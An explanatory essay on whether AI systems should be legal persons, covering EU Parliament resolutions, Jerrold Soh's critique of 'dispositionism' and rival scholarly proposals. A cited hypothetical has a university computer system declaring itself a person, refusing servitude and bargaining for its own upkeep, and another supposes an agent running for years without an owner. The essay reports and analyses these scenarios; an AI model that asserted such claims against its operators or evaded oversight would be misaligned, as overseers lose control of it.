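# Jerrold Soh on legal personality for artificial intelligence

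## Legal personality and the European Parliament's "electronic persons"

Jerrold Soh is an assistant professor of law at Singapore Management University. In "Legal Dispositionism and Artificially-Intelligent Attributions" (*Legal Studies*, 2023), he argues that the law need not make AI systems legal persons, because it can attribute what they do to the people and companies that build, deploy and use them. He uses "dispositionism" for what he sees as the mistake of explaining an AI system's behaviour by an inner character or will of its own.

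The practical problem behind the debate is who pays when a machine causes harm and no human involved did anything obviously wrong. One proposal is to make the machine itself liable, which would require it to be a legal person.

### What a legal person is

Legal personality, or legal personhood, is the status of being able to hold rights or duties in law. A legal person can typically own property, make contracts, sue, be sued and owe damages. Every human being has this status from birth. Companies have it too, so a legal person need not be human. A company owns its buildings and owes its debts in its own name, and its shareholders ordinarily lose no more than they put in. Because a company has no mind of its own, its directors and employees make decisions and sign documents for it, and the law counts their acts as the company's.

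In *Legal Personhood*, the legal philosopher Visa Kurki (2023) contrasts two ways of defining a legal person. On what he calls the Orthodox View, anything that holds, or can hold, legal rights or duties is a legal person, and everything else is a thing. This definition is simple but doesn't fit intermediate cases well. Slaves in the United States before the Civil War were property for most purposes, yet courts could convict them of crimes, and they could appeal. Animals today have legal protections that look much like rights, but few lawyers would call them persons.

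Under Kurki's own account, the Bundle Theory, legal personality is a cluster of separate entitlements and burdens, which he calls incidents. Some are passive, meaning that the holder need not be able to do anything: protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity, the capacity to own property, immunity from being owned, and standing in court. An infant has all of these. The active incidents are managing one's own affairs without a representative, for instance by making contracts, and being answerable for one's conduct in criminal law and tort (the law of compensation for harm). Adults of sound mind normally have both sets. An entity can hold some incidents, for a limited purpose, without the rest. Kurki concedes that this blurs the border between persons and everything else.

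If he is right, a legislature that wanted a robot to pay damages could make it liable, let it own the money to pay them and allow it to be sued, without also giving it a vote or protection against being switched off. That does not settle whether such a limited status would be worth creating, a question the European Parliament came close to asking.

### The resolution of 2017

The idea reached the Parliament in a 2016 draft motion. According to Fortune (2016), the draft asked the European Commission, the EU body that proposes legislation, to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons with specific rights and obligations". The VDMA, a German association that represents companies such as Siemens and the robot maker Kuka, objected that the proposals were too complicated and premature. The motion no longer contained the quoted wording when the full Parliament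 voted on 16 February 2017.

In 2017 the European Parliament passed *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution with recommendations. Parliament used it to ask the Commission to propose a law, and the resolution itself enacted nothing. Its first recital mentions Frankenstein's Monster, the myth of Pygmalion, Prague's Golem and the robot of the Czech writer Karel Čapek. Critics, including Soh, have given that opening much attention, though the later reasoning on liability is drier.

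Parliament accepted that existing law covers harm traceable to a manufacturer, operator, owner or user who could have foreseen and avoided it. The law could also, it added, hold such people strictly liable (liable without proof of fault). But it worried that a robot that learns from its own experience might cause damage nobody foresaw, in which case the traditional rules "would not make it possible to identify the party responsible for providing compensation". Lawyers call this an accountability gap, meaning harm for which existing law can supposedly hold nobody liable.

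Paragraph 59 lists six solutions for the Commission to study. Five of them concern insurance, funds and registration:

- compulsory insurance for certain categories of robot, which producers or owners would take out as they do for cars;
- a compensation fund that would do more than cover uninsured damage;
- limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who pay into a fund or jointly take out insurance;
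- a choice between one general fund and separate funds for each category of robot, with either a single fee or periodic contributions;
- an individual number for each robot in an EU register, where anyone dealing with the robot could look up its fund, the limits of its liability for property damage and the names of the contributors.

The sixth, the famous paragraph 59(f), proposes "creating a specific legal status for robots in the long run", under which "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots" could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Parliament also suggested "possibly applying electronic personality to cases where robots make autonomous decisions" or otherwise deal with "third parties independently".

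The proposal is much weaker than its reputation suggests. Parliament asked the Commission only to consider electronic personhood as a long-term possibility, and three paragraphs earlier it had stated that for now responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot". It also suggested that the longer a robot's training, the greater its trainer's responsibility should be. The annex, which sets out what Parliament wanted in the legislation, provides for compulsory insurance and a fund in its part on civil liability, but not for electronic persons.

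The other five items also make the sixth, electronic personality, look less necessary. A robot starts with no money, so an electronic person could pay for damage only from an insurance policy or fund that humans had paid for, unless it kept its own earnings (an idea Gizmodo reported at the time, citing Politico). Once the policy and the fund exist, the law can let victims claim on them directly, whether or not the robot is a person. Personality would add a named defendant and perhaps shield the manufacturer from victims' claims, but the limited-liability item would have partly protected the manufacturer anyway.

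### The experts' open letter

In early 2018 the Commission was drafting its first strategy paper on AI and robotics. Nathalie Nevejans, who taught law at the University of Artois and sat on the ethics committee of CNRS, France's national research agency, feared that the paper would include electronic personality. She wrote the Commission an open letter "to fight against this drift" (Nevejans, *AI and Robotics*, 2018). In April Euronews (2018) reported more than 150 signatories from robotics, AI, law, medical science and ethics. Gizmodo counted 156, from 14 countries, including the roboticists Noel Sharkey and Raja Chatila. By 8 June there were 257, according to *Legal Status of Robots* (RENFORCE Blog, 2018), a Utrecht University post whose author had also decided to sign.

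The signatories first challenged the claim that nobody could prove liability for the acts of self-learning robots. They wrote that it rested on "an overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots", a shallow understanding of unpredictability, and science fiction. They were judging the machines of 2018, so anyone who relies on their judgement now has to reassess it for current systems. The RENFORCE post makes a related objection that holds up better today. Parliament had defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to take and carry out decisions "independently of external control or influence", and it is hard to see how anything that somebody built could meet that definition.

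They then turned to the legal models that an electronic person might copy. If its status were modelled on that of a human being, they argued, the robot would acquire human rights, such as dignity, integrity, remuneration and citizenship, in conflict with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. This argument works only if legal personality must be granted as a whole. On Kurki's account it can be granted in part, and paragraph 59(f) mentions a duty to pay for damage but no rights.

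Their objection to the company model is harder to answer. They wrote that a company has human beings who represent and direct it, and a robot does not. Somebody has to receive the claim, instruct a lawyer and authorise the payment. A legislature could appoint a representative, as the law does for infants, but then a human being is running the defendant's affairs, and one may ask why the victim should not sue whoever profits from the robot. Critics who had not signed the letter shared this concern. Kate Darling, a specialist in robot ethics, told Gizmodo that the status "sets the wrong incentives for manufacturers".

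### The resolution of 2020

Three years later Parliament dropped the idea in a second resolution with recommendations, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020). It adopted the resolution on 20 October by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. Paragraph 7 states that it is "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems" because harm from them is "nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with the systems". Soh reads the two resolutions as expressing opposed views of what an AI system is.

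In the same paragraph, Parliament still took the problem of 2017 seriously. It thought that opacity, connectivity and autonomy could make it "very difficult or even impossible" to trace a particular harmful act to a human input or design decision. It answered that liability does not depend on tracing the act, because the law can hold liable whoever creates, maintains or controls the risk, as it already does with car owners.

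A draft regulation in the annex turns this into rules. The "operator" pays, and the term covers both frontend and backend operators. A frontend operator has some control over the risk of running the system and benefits from its operation. A backend operator continuously defines the system's features and supplies data and essential support. If there are several operators, a victim may recover the whole sum from any one of them, and the operators then divide it according to how much control each had.

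An official list would name the high-risk systems, whose operators would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance. Operators could not avoid liability by showing that they took due care or that the system acted autonomously in causing the harm. Only *force majeure*, an event outside anyone's control, would excuse them. Compensation would be capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or for serious immaterial harm that causes a verifiable economic loss.

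Liability for all other systems would depend on fault, which the law would presume. Operators could escape liability by proving either that someone had activated the system without their knowledge, despite reasonable precautions, or that they had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and kept it updated. Here too, they could not defend themselves by arguing that the AI itself had caused the harm. If a hacker caused the harm and was untraceable or penniless, the operator would pay.

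The scheme shows that a legislature can close most of the supposed gap without creating a new legal person. But it is less generous than it first looks, because the caps apply to each operation of a system rather than to each victim. If one accident killed ten people, their families would share €2 million, an average of €200,000 per death. Parliament also came to oppose a publicly funded EU compensation mechanism, and suggested that member states set up temporary funds for exceptional disasters.

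### European law since 2020

The draft regulation never became law. Later EU laws keep the draft's premise that humans and companies are responsible for AI, but omit its special liability regime.

The AI Act, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page describes as the first legal framework on AI anywhere, regulates safety. Companies that provide or deploy AI systems must meet its requirements, and regulators can penalise those that don't. The Act does not give an injured person a claim for damages. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, was meant to make it easier for victims to obtain evidence and prove causation in fault-based claims. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

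The withdrawal is still disputed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability act in October 2026, while Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. Parts of the Act are not yet in force, and a package of amendments on which Kokalari led Parliament's work has cut it back and delayed a core part. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, links the renewed calls to recent incidents with AI agents, systems that plan and act over several steps with little human input. Some of the dispute concerns harm during testing, before a company has put anything on the market. The two sides disagree about which companies should pay and what proof should be required, and electronic persons are not part of the debate.

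The EU has had rules on liability for defective products since 1985 and, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* page, updated them in 2024. The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if a defect in the agent injures someone, but not if the agent only loses the customer's money. ActuIA's example is JPMorgan, which leaves its AI agent's losses with the client. This gap in the directive exists because legislators chose which losses to cover, and making the agent a legal person would fill it only if somebody also gave the agent money to pay with.

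### Britain and the American states

Outside the EU, the question is still open in some places and closed in others. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, raised separate legal personality for AI in a July 2025 discussion paper as one radical option for cases in which no person would be liable. It did not propose adopting the idea.

By contrast, the American states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed statutes in 2022, 2023 and 2024 respectively that deny personhood to AI. All three statutes also deny it to animals and parts of the natural environment; campaigners elsewhere have won legal personality for rivers and forests. More states may follow. In *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, James (2026) reported in September that Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic state representative in Kentucky, was introducing a bill to confirm that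 AI cannot be a person. Her bill would also stop defendants from using AI to avoid criminal liability, which denying personhood alone does not do.

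## Soh's argument that AI systems should not be treated as actors in their own right

In *Legal dispositionism and artificially-intelligent attributions*, Soh starts from what he calls the "missing person" problem. Someone hurt by a careless human driver sues the driver, but when software drives, there is no driver to sue, and lawyers ask who is liable instead. Morgan, in *Tort and Autonomous Vehicle Accidents*, describes the difficulty for England and Wales, where compensation for road accidents rests on negligence and compulsory insurance. A vehicle is not a person, so an accident it causes has no negligent driver. Lawyers ask similar questions about AI systems that make contracts, defame people or produce art.

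Soh thinks this way of putting it is too simple. The law doesn't always require the person who pays to have done the harmful act, because rules of attribution let a court treat one party's act, or the liability for it, as another's. A company can be liable for its employees' wrongs, a landlord for a tenant's nuisance (unreasonable interference with the neighbours' use of their land) and an animal's keeper for its bite. Employees are a weaker comparison for AI than animals are, because an employer is liable for a wrong committed by a person, and an AI system cannot commit a legal wrong. An animal is a closer match, since it moves by itself, can surprise its keeper and has no legal personality.

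According to Soh, lawyers do not apply such rules to AI because the systems look autonomous. He draws on psychology to explain why that impression is so strong.

### Disposition and situation

Attribution theory is the branch of psychology that studies how people explain behaviour. It distinguishes dispositionism, which explains behaviour mainly by a person's character, wants and will, from situationism, which explains it mainly by outside circumstances. In a blog post, *Attributing Legal Consequences to and from AI Systems*, Soh gives the example of a student who fails a test. A dispositionist blames a lack of intelligence or diligence, while a situationist looks at how hard the test was, what it left out and the student's living circumstances at the time.

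Legal fault often rests on dispositionist ideas such as intention and consent. For example, keeping a dropped wallet shows dishonesty, and the dishonesty justifies the blame. Situationists reply that people far too readily attribute distinctive behaviour to distinctive character and overlook the circumstances. They call this mistake the fundamental attribution error.

The situationists' best-known evidence is Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, published in 1963. Volunteers believed they were giving electric shocks to a person in another room, whose protests were staged, and 65 per cent continued to the maximum of 450 volts. Situationists attribute this to the experimenter's authority and the gradual increase in voltage rather than to cruelty. Soh concedes that critics have attacked Milgram's work in two waves, arguing that people have misrepresented and misinterpreted it. He also notes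 that social psychologists now mostly explain behaviour by disposition and situation together, though they still disagree about how much each contributes. His argument requires only the moderate claim that the law gives situation too little weight.

Even the moderate claim is about humans. It can explain why lawyers might misdescribe an AI system, but Soh needs evidence about how the systems work to show that lawyers have misdescribed them. He turns to that evidence later.

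Soh's legal example is *Miller v Jackson*, a 1977 English case in which the Millers sued a cricket club because balls kept landing on their property. The three judges heard the same evidence but described it differently. Lord Denning, who dissented in the club's favour, described the Millers as newcomers with no love of cricket who had asked the court to stop the game. He said the club had been polite and had done all it could short of giving up play. The two judges in the majority emphasised the danger to the family. One wrote of a ball that had just missed the window of a room where the Millers' son was sitting, and the other wrote of balls "falling like thunderbolts from the heavens".

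Soh points out that the majority made the Millers look passive by making the balls look active, although a ball moves only when somebody hits it. He compares an AI system to the ball, and its developers, operators and users to the batters. He calls entities like the ball and the AI system situational characters, meaning that outside forces move them more than inner ones do.

*Miller v Jackson* cannot show that the description produced the decision, because a judge may decide on other grounds and then describe the facts to suit the result. Soh partly allows for this, since he says the framing helps to predict how judges justify their decisions as well as how they decide.

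Soh has better evidence in the defamation cases about Google's search engine. Some courts held that Google had not published the defamatory results because its "robots" had produced them without human input. An Australian judge held that Google did intend to publish them, since it had designed its systems to produce such results. Soh admits that the facts differed, because Google knew of the material in some cases and not in others. But in *Google v Defteros* (2022), the judges of Australia's High Court divided over a single set of facts. The majority thought Google's part in communicating the material was not active enough, while the dissenters thought it had taken part intentionally.

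### Two descriptions of the same technology

Soh reads the European Parliament's two resolutions in the same way. He observes that AI did not become less sophisticated after 2017, but by 2020 Parliament had gone from describing it as an intelligent being comparable to Frankenstein's Monster to describing it as software that people build and deploy.

The contrast is slightly overstated, since the 2017 text already placed responsibility on humans for the time being. By 2020 Parliament also had a detailed liability scheme to propose, which was enough reason to drop the idea of electronic persons, regardless of how its members viewed robots.

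Soh is more convincing on the word "autonomous". Simon Chesterman, in *The Problem of Autonomy* (2020), distinguishes automated functions such as cruise control, which a driver supervises, from autonomous driving, in which the vehicle can make decisions without the driver. The Society of Automotive Engineers, whose six levels of driving automation most legal writers use, has avoided the word since 2016 because, it says, autonomy in law means self-government, whereas even the most advanced driving systems run on algorithms and obey their users' commands. Engineers also call any system autonomous if it can make decisions independently, which Soh notes would include a thermostat. A lawyer who adopts the engineers' word but gives it the legal meaning is assuming that the system governs itself, which is the point in dispute.

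Companies can profit when people treat AI systems as actors. In *The Executive's Guide to Getting AI Wrong*, an article for managers, Soh argues that calling a car "self-driving" shifts blame from its maker to the car. He admits that when he sold AI to legal organisations, he used to compare it to babies who knew little beyond the data they had received, because he knew it would help sales.

Stephen Thaler, who developed the AI system DABUS, named it as the inventor in patent applications around the world. An Australian judge accepted this in 2021, assuming that DABUS was autonomous in that it set its own goals and could select its own data, but an appeal court found no evidence for the assumption and reversed him. According to The Artificial Inventor Project, which is behind the applications, Thaler had lost for good in Australia, the United States, the United Kingdom and several other places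 by March 2026. South Africa has granted a patent that names DABUS, without examining the invention's merits. Germany's highest civil court requires a human inventor, but accepts as the inventor a person who merely caused the invention to be made. Appeals continue in five countries, including Canada and China.

### The technical argument

To show that AI systems really are situational characters, Soh describes two simple programs that predict recidivism, meaning whether an offender will commit another crime. A programmer writes the first by hand:

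score = 2 × previous convictions + 3 × violent previous convictions + 1 × age at first conviction

The second comes from machine learning, in which an algorithm calculates the weights from data about past offenders:

score = 1.0 × previous convictions + 1.5 × violent previous convictions − 0.1 × age at first conviction

Take an invented offender with four previous convictions, two of them violent, the first at the age of 20.

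| Factor | Offender | Points, hand-written formula | Points, learned formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous convictions | 4 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 1.0 × 4 = 4 |
| Violent previous convictions | 2 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 1.5 × 2 = 3 |
| Age at first conviction | 20 | 1 × 20 = 20 | −0.1 × 20 = −2 |
| Score | | 34 | 5 |

The two totals are on different scales, so it makes no sense to compare 34 with 5. What one can compare is how each formula treats a change. If the first conviction had come at 30, the hand-written score would rise to 44 and the learned score would fall to 4. The programmer's formula counts a late start in crime as a bad sign, and the learned formula counts it as a good one. (Soh says himself that the hand-written formula would be unsuited to real use. He also says that violent convictions affect its score the most, which is true per conviction, but here age supplies 20 of the 34 points.)

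A learning algorithm, rather than a programmer, set the weight of −0.1. Gradient descent, a common method of finding such weights, typically starts with every weight at zero, so the formula predicts that nobody will re-offend. The learning algorithm repeatedly compares the formula's predictions with what the offenders in the data did, measures the total error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Machine learning therefore involves two algorithms, one that produces the weights and one that uses them to make predictions. People choose the data, the learning algorithm and the task, and Soh concludes that any disposition the system has comes from those choices and from the inputs it receives in use.

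He extends this to neural networks, which link many small calculations in layers, with each layer's outputs becoming the next layer's inputs. Computer scientists call these calculations "neurons" and speak of "attention" and "memory". In Soh's view, these terms are metaphors for statistics and make the mathematics appear to have a mind.

A large network may have billions of weights, and nobody may be able to say in practice why it gave a particular answer. Soh accepts that this is a problem for victims, who often have to prove a specific defect and identify the person at fault for it. But he argues that being opaque doesn't make a system autonomous. The legal system is opaque to most people, and even the best lawyers often cannot predict its outcomes, yet nobody concludes that it acts autonomously and deserves rights and duties. He is right, because people's inability to explain a system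 reflects the limits of their knowledge and doesn't show that the system governs itself.

Soh is less convincing when he asks what linking a hundred thousand regressions (simple statistical formulas like the learned one above) would change, given that a single regression is not autonomous. A single brain cell isn't autonomous either, yet linking billions of them evidently does change something. So showing that a system consists of mathematics does not by itself settle whether it is autonomous. Soh also relies on the premise that today's AI systems cannot act beyond what people have programmed them to do. His recidivism predictor cannot propose a law to reduce violent crime, and Sophia, a humanoid chatbot that once said it would destroy humans, can only produce text. Both are narrow systems, and AI agents are a harder test of the premise.

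### Why companies are different

Lawyers treat companies as persons without supposing that they have minds. Soh doesn't object to this habit as such, and he allows that talking about what an opaque AI system "wants" may be the most practical way to manage it. But he distinguishes companies from AI systems in two ways. First, a company becomes a person by meeting formal requirements, such as registration, and nobody argues that it should be one solely because it acts autonomously. Second, when a lawyer says that a company wanted to break a contract, the wish belongs to the humans who run it, whereas there is only a formula behind an AI system's "wants".

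The point about formal requirements defeats any argument that AI systems should have legal personality simply because they are autonomous. But a legislature could set formal requirements for AI systems too, perhaps through a register like the one Parliament suggested in 2017. The absence of human decision-makers, which the signatories of the 2018 open letter also stressed, is harder to fix through legislation.

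### Developer D, system S and operator O

Soh ends the article with a method for courts. In a hypothetical case, a developer, D, makes an AI system, S, which does something harmful. D argues that S acted autonomously, independently of D's control, intention and design.

The court first establishes what S technically is, ignoring any description that makes it sound like a person. Judges may lack the expertise for this, so Soh would put the burden of proof on whichever party pleads that the system is autonomous. That party usually knows the system best.

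Whatever the answer, the court then identifies everyone who shaped S's behaviour. D is the first to consider, but D may have sold S to an operator, O, who used it somewhere D had expressly warned against. Soh cites the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", a human who has little control over a complex system but takes most of the blame when it fails. Considering everyone involved makes it less likely that the blame will fall on whoever was closest to the failure. It also means that D cannot escape liability just by winning the argument about autonomy. The method therefore depends less on Soh's technical claims than the rest of the article does.

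Finally, the court chooses among these parties, mainly by how much each contributed to what S did. It can divide damages in proportion. A contract cannot be split this way, so Soh suggests attributing it to the party that contributed most.

In an invented example, suppose S is a delivery robot. D warned O not to run it after dark, but O did, and the robot injured a pedestrian. The court sets damages at €100,000. It finds that O contributed 70 per cent of the risk and that D contributed 30 per cent by training the robot on too few images of people in poor light. O therefore pays €70,000 and D pays €30,000. D's share would be larger if D had also known from its own tests that the robot sometimes missed people in daylight and had not disclosed it.

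Soh offers no scale for turning contributions into percentages, so two judges could reasonably divide the same €100,000 differently. He also wants the court to judge each party in its circumstances, including what the others did and the scientific knowledge available at the time. He concedes that such inquiries may be more complex and expensive than lawyers are used to. He accepts that this may be a reason to move towards no-fault compensation paid for by the industry, but leaves that question to future work.

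### Control without steering

The method assumes that D can be responsible for a machine it was not steering. Soh (2021) had already argued for this in detail in *Towards a Control-Centric Account of Tort Liability for Automated Vehicles*. Many writers think that accident law cannot deal with driverless cars because it centres on drivers. Soh replies that drivers were liable only because they controlled the vehicle, and that control in tort law means being in a position to determine the risk of harm. Physical steering is only one way of doing that.

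The cases he cites support this. In *Armes v Nottinghamshire County Council*, the court held an English council liable for abuse by foster parents with whom it had placed a child. The council did not run the household day to day, but it had powers to approve, inspect and supervise the foster parents and to remove the child. The council still had control even though the foster parents were fully autonomous.

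Soh identifies four groups with this kind of control. Manufacturers determine the risks from hardware such as brakes. Developers decide how extensively to train the software, how strictly to test it and whether to release it. Fleet operators choose which system to run, monitor it and decide whether to put a safety driver on board. Consumers can add to the risk through their settings, and Soh's example is Tesla's "Mad Max" option for abrupt lane changes.

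Soh also responds to the argument that nobody can foresee what a learning system will do. In one lawsuit, the complaint alleged that a Tesla on Autopilot had left its lane and driven into a concrete barrier. Tesla need not have foreseen that particular swerve to owe a duty of care, because careless design could foreseeably injure somebody in the car. On this view, unpredictability counts against the developer, because such systems are known to behave unexpectedly at times.

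That establishes whom a victim can sue, but the victim still has to prove negligence. Soh suggests relying on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a court infer negligence from an unexplained accident of a kind that doesn't ordinarily happen without it. The rule also requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of the cause, which is hard to reconcile with an account that divides control among four groups. Soh says a fault in unmodified, properly maintained software is arguably within the exclusive control of those who made it, but accepts that this depends on the facts.

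If several parties were careless, a court could divide liability among them or allow the victim to claim the whole sum from any one of them. In the invented case above, if O is bankrupt, the pedestrian collects €30,000 from D under the first rule and €100,000 under the second.

The 2021 article deals with liability based on fault, mainly in Australian law, and leaves open what a reasonable developer should do. The accidents it discusses all involved privately owned cars with partial automation, and Soh took the facts from the victims' allegations.

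### The limits Soh sets

The 2023 article, which *Legal Studies* accepted on 6 December 2022, has a wider subject, but Soh restricts it to AI systems in use and development at the time. He does not address whether anyone could build "strong AI", the philosopher John Searle's term for a machine that really thinks, or how the law should treat one. In his blog post, written while the article was awaiting publication, he applies the argument to large language models such as GPT and LLaMA. He grants that their outputs are remarkably human-like, but maintains that humans still determine the training data, code and place of use that dictate what the models do.

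## The scholarly case for AI personality and the other objections to it

Soh thinks that every argument for making AI systems legal persons depends, openly or not, on misdescribing how they work. He sorts the arguments into two groups, citing Chesterman's *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (2020) for the distinction. Inherent arguments appeal to qualities of the AI system itself, such as intelligence, autonomy or consciousness, while instrumental arguments appeal to the benefits of granting personality, such as giving victims somebody to sue.

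### Arguments from what an AI system is

Hubbard (2011), in *Do Androids Dream?*, imagines a university's computer system sending a message to everyone at the university. The system says it is now a person, refuses to be a slave, and offers 70 per cent of its computing capacity in exchange for power and upkeep.

The system claims that it has the capacities that make humans persons and is therefore entitled to own itself. Hubbard, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, proposes a test for those capacities. The system must be able to interact with its environment and engage in complex thought and communication. It must have a sense of being a self and care about carrying out a plan for its life. It must also be able to live in a community with other persons, if only out of mutual self-interest. Companies fail this test because they can think and act only through the people who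 run them.

Hubbard draws on John Locke to argue that the capacities justify the right. Locke argued in 1690 that humans should be equal because they belong to the same species and have the use of the same faculties. Hubbard asks why it should matter that somebody made a machine if it has equivalent faculties. The resulting claim is a presumption that a good enough reason could defeat, and Hubbard accepts that protecting humanity's dominant position might be such a reason.

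Locke also thought that people own what their labour produces, which seems to imply that a machine's maker owns it. Hubbard replies that parents make and raise children without owning them. He grants that parents know they are investing in a person, whereas a company that spends millions on a supercomputer expects a return. He proposes that the machine owe the cost of its production as a debt, and that the company bear whatever part is too large to repay.

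Hubbard leaves open the harder problem of copying. If someone duplicates a self-conscious program along with its memories, it is unclear whether each copy should get a vote and which of them should be liable for wrongs the original committed.

The status Hubbard describes is very different from a company's. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, distinguish fictional persons, which the law creates and can abolish, from human beings, who exist whether or not anyone registers them and whom the law merely recognises. They use the United Nations term "legal identity" for the second status, which brings basic rights such as life, due process and freedom from slavery. In their view, nothing can have both kinds of personality. Parliament's electronic person would have been a fictional person, while Hubbard's computer is asking for legal identity.

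Alexander and colleagues worry mainly about whether the law will stay consistent. People may want to marry their companion robots, leave them money or set them free, and nobody can do any of these things with an object. They expect that if the law keeps classifying every future AI system as an object, courts will produce convoluted rulings and countries will adopt conflicting rules. They would consider personality only for systems that are suitably advanced and distinguishable as individuals.

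Soh replies that inherent arguments rest directly on dispositionism, because they infer an inner character from outward behaviour. He makes the same objection to the Turing test, which counts a machine as intelligent if people conversing with it cannot tell that it is a machine. He says that speaking like a human does not show that the machine thinks like one.

That is a good answer to anyone who wants rights for a chatbot because it talks like a person. It doesn't refute Hubbard, who wrote in 2011 that, companies aside, the artefacts he was discussing did not yet exist. Hubbard says what should follow if a machine has certain capacities, and Soh says that today's machines lack them, so both could be right. They would disagree over the evidence, because Hubbard considers a behavioural test for machines and Soh would examine the mechanism instead, though neither approach settles the matter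 by itself.

### Arguments from usefulness

Čerka and colleagues, whom Soh quotes, argue that victims will struggle to hold developers liable because AI systems can make decisions "independently of the will of their developers, operators or producers". Soh answers that instrumental arguments like this one implicitly rely on dispositionism, because they assume an accountability gap that exists only if the system's autonomy prevents existing law from working.

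This directly answers Čerka's argument. A dog also bites independently of its keeper's will, and the keeper is still liable. Soh concedes that victims may have trouble proving what went wrong inside an opaque system, but the remedy for that is an easier rule of proof.

Soh puts Koops, Hildebrandt and Jaquet-Chiffelle's *Bridging the Accountability Gap* (2010) in the same group and quotes its remark that AI is becoming "increasingly autonomous". But autonomy is only half of the paper's argument. The paper covers anything that acts at a distance from the person behind it (the "principal"), including an eBay user's pseudonym, which has no will at all. The law is clear that the person using the pseudonym is liable, but finding that person, who may live in another country, is difficult and may cost more than the victim lost.

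Koops and colleagues propose dealing with such entities in three stages. In the short term, courts stretch existing law. If a shopping agent has a bug and buys a camera outside its owner's price range, a court can treat the owner's general intention to use the agent as covering each purchase, so the seller gets paid. The owner then bears a risk that is hard to control, which may put people off using agents. An owner can limit the risk by setting up a company to act as the agent's principal.

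In the medium term, a legislature could open a public register of agents and give registered agents limited personality with strict liability. An agent would earn a small commission on each transaction and pay damages from its savings and insurance. Koops and colleagues say that whether the agent is truly autonomous matters little, or perhaps not at all, for this limited status. They reserve full personality, with "posthuman" rights, for a third stage, when machines have become self-conscious.

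In 2010 they thought that existing law worked well enough for the time being and that limited personality was not yet necessary. They also warned that limited personality could leave victims worse off if victims could sue only the agent and not its owner, because an agent that keeps changing form and moving between computers may be impossible to identify.

Rivers (2026), in *Robots from Venus, Robots from Mars*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, makes two further arguments that need no claim about machine minds. Rivers deals only with narrow AI, which pursues goals that people have set and presumably cannot feel pleasure or pain. The first argument is that autonomous weapons should have a legal duty not to direct attacks against civilians, because they act as quasi-employees of a military enterprise. An employer's liability depends on a wrong by the employee, so if the weapon had a duty and breached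 it, the enterprise could be liable. Personality would then help victims bring claims against the humans behind the machine. A statute could achieve the same result by making the enterprise liable directly, as the law does with keepers of animals.

The other argument is about humanoid sex robots. Rivers would give them rights against what the thesis calls robotic sexual violence, partly because selling and using such robots may deepen injustices that already make it hard to enforce the rights of women and girls. Soh's reply about accountability gaps doesn't address this argument, which isn't about whom to hold liable. The natural response is that a legislature could ban the conduct without giving the robot any rights.

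### An agent without an owner

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, give the most developed recent version of the instrumental case in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025). They ask which duties and rights it would be useful to give to which systems, rather than what an AI system really is, and they think a society can answer that without first settling whether any of the systems is conscious. Like Kurki, they treat personality as a bundle, and they put even more weight on how freely a society can separate its parts. They model this on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on property, in which a person can be free to farm a field without being free to sell it. An AI system could likewise be subject to sanctions without having a vote.

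Their main example is a program that earns enough to pay for its own servers. Its owner dies, and the program runs for years before it harms someone. The program may also consist of open-source code from contributors all over the world, with no single developer who is an obvious target, so it is unclear whom the victim should sue.

Leibo and colleagues find a precedent in maritime law. Ships can do enormous damage, and their owners may be far away or hidden behind shell companies. A claimant can therefore bring an action *in rem* ("against a thing"), in which a court arrests the ship itself. If the owners do not defend it and satisfy the claim, the court can sell the ship and pay the claimant from the proceeds. In the same way, a court could seize an AI agent's operating funds or "arrest" its software. The agent would need a stable address, such as an entry in a register or a cryptographic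 identity.

Soh's reply does not address this argument, which does not depend on whether the program wants anything or governs itself. His recidivism formula would raise the same problem if somebody gave it a bank account and disappeared. The rules of attribution can make the owner liable, but the victim gets nothing if nobody can find the owner.

Still, this argument does not establish that an AI agent should be a legal person. Alexander and colleagues deny that an action *in rem* makes a ship a person. They cite an American case of 1828, *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, in which nobody supposed that the casks had legal standing. Naming the casks as defendant let the court decide who was entitled to them and bind everyone with an interest in them, including people it could not identify. If that is right, a court could take an AI agent's money in the same way and still treat the agent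 as a thing. The disagreement is partly about words, since Leibo and colleagues would call the agent a person to the extent that a court can name and sanction it. But if seizing the money is all the victim needs, a legislature can provide for that without granting the agent any broader personality.

There may also be very little to seize. Suppose the program earns €400 a month and spends €300 on servers. After five years it has saved €6,000, and it then causes a loss of €50,000. The victim recovers €6,000 whether the program is a person or property, and is still €44,000 short. The program could have spent some of its surplus on insurance, but a law can require insurance without making the program a person, for example by forbidding hosting companies to run uninsured agents.

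The comparison with ships has another weakness. Arresting a ship works because the ship is valuable and in the harbour. A court that arrests one copy of a program may leave others running, and the money may be outside the court's jurisdiction.

Ownerless programs should also be rarer than the example suggests. When an owner dies, property ordinarily passes to heirs or, if there are none, to the state, and somebody still supplies the servers. Soh's method would have a court look at these people, but it might find that the heirs never knew about the program and that the hosting company contributed almost nothing to the harm. The victim would then have no one to recover damages from. A compensation fund could pay instead, as such funds do in many countries for people injured by hit-and-run drivers.

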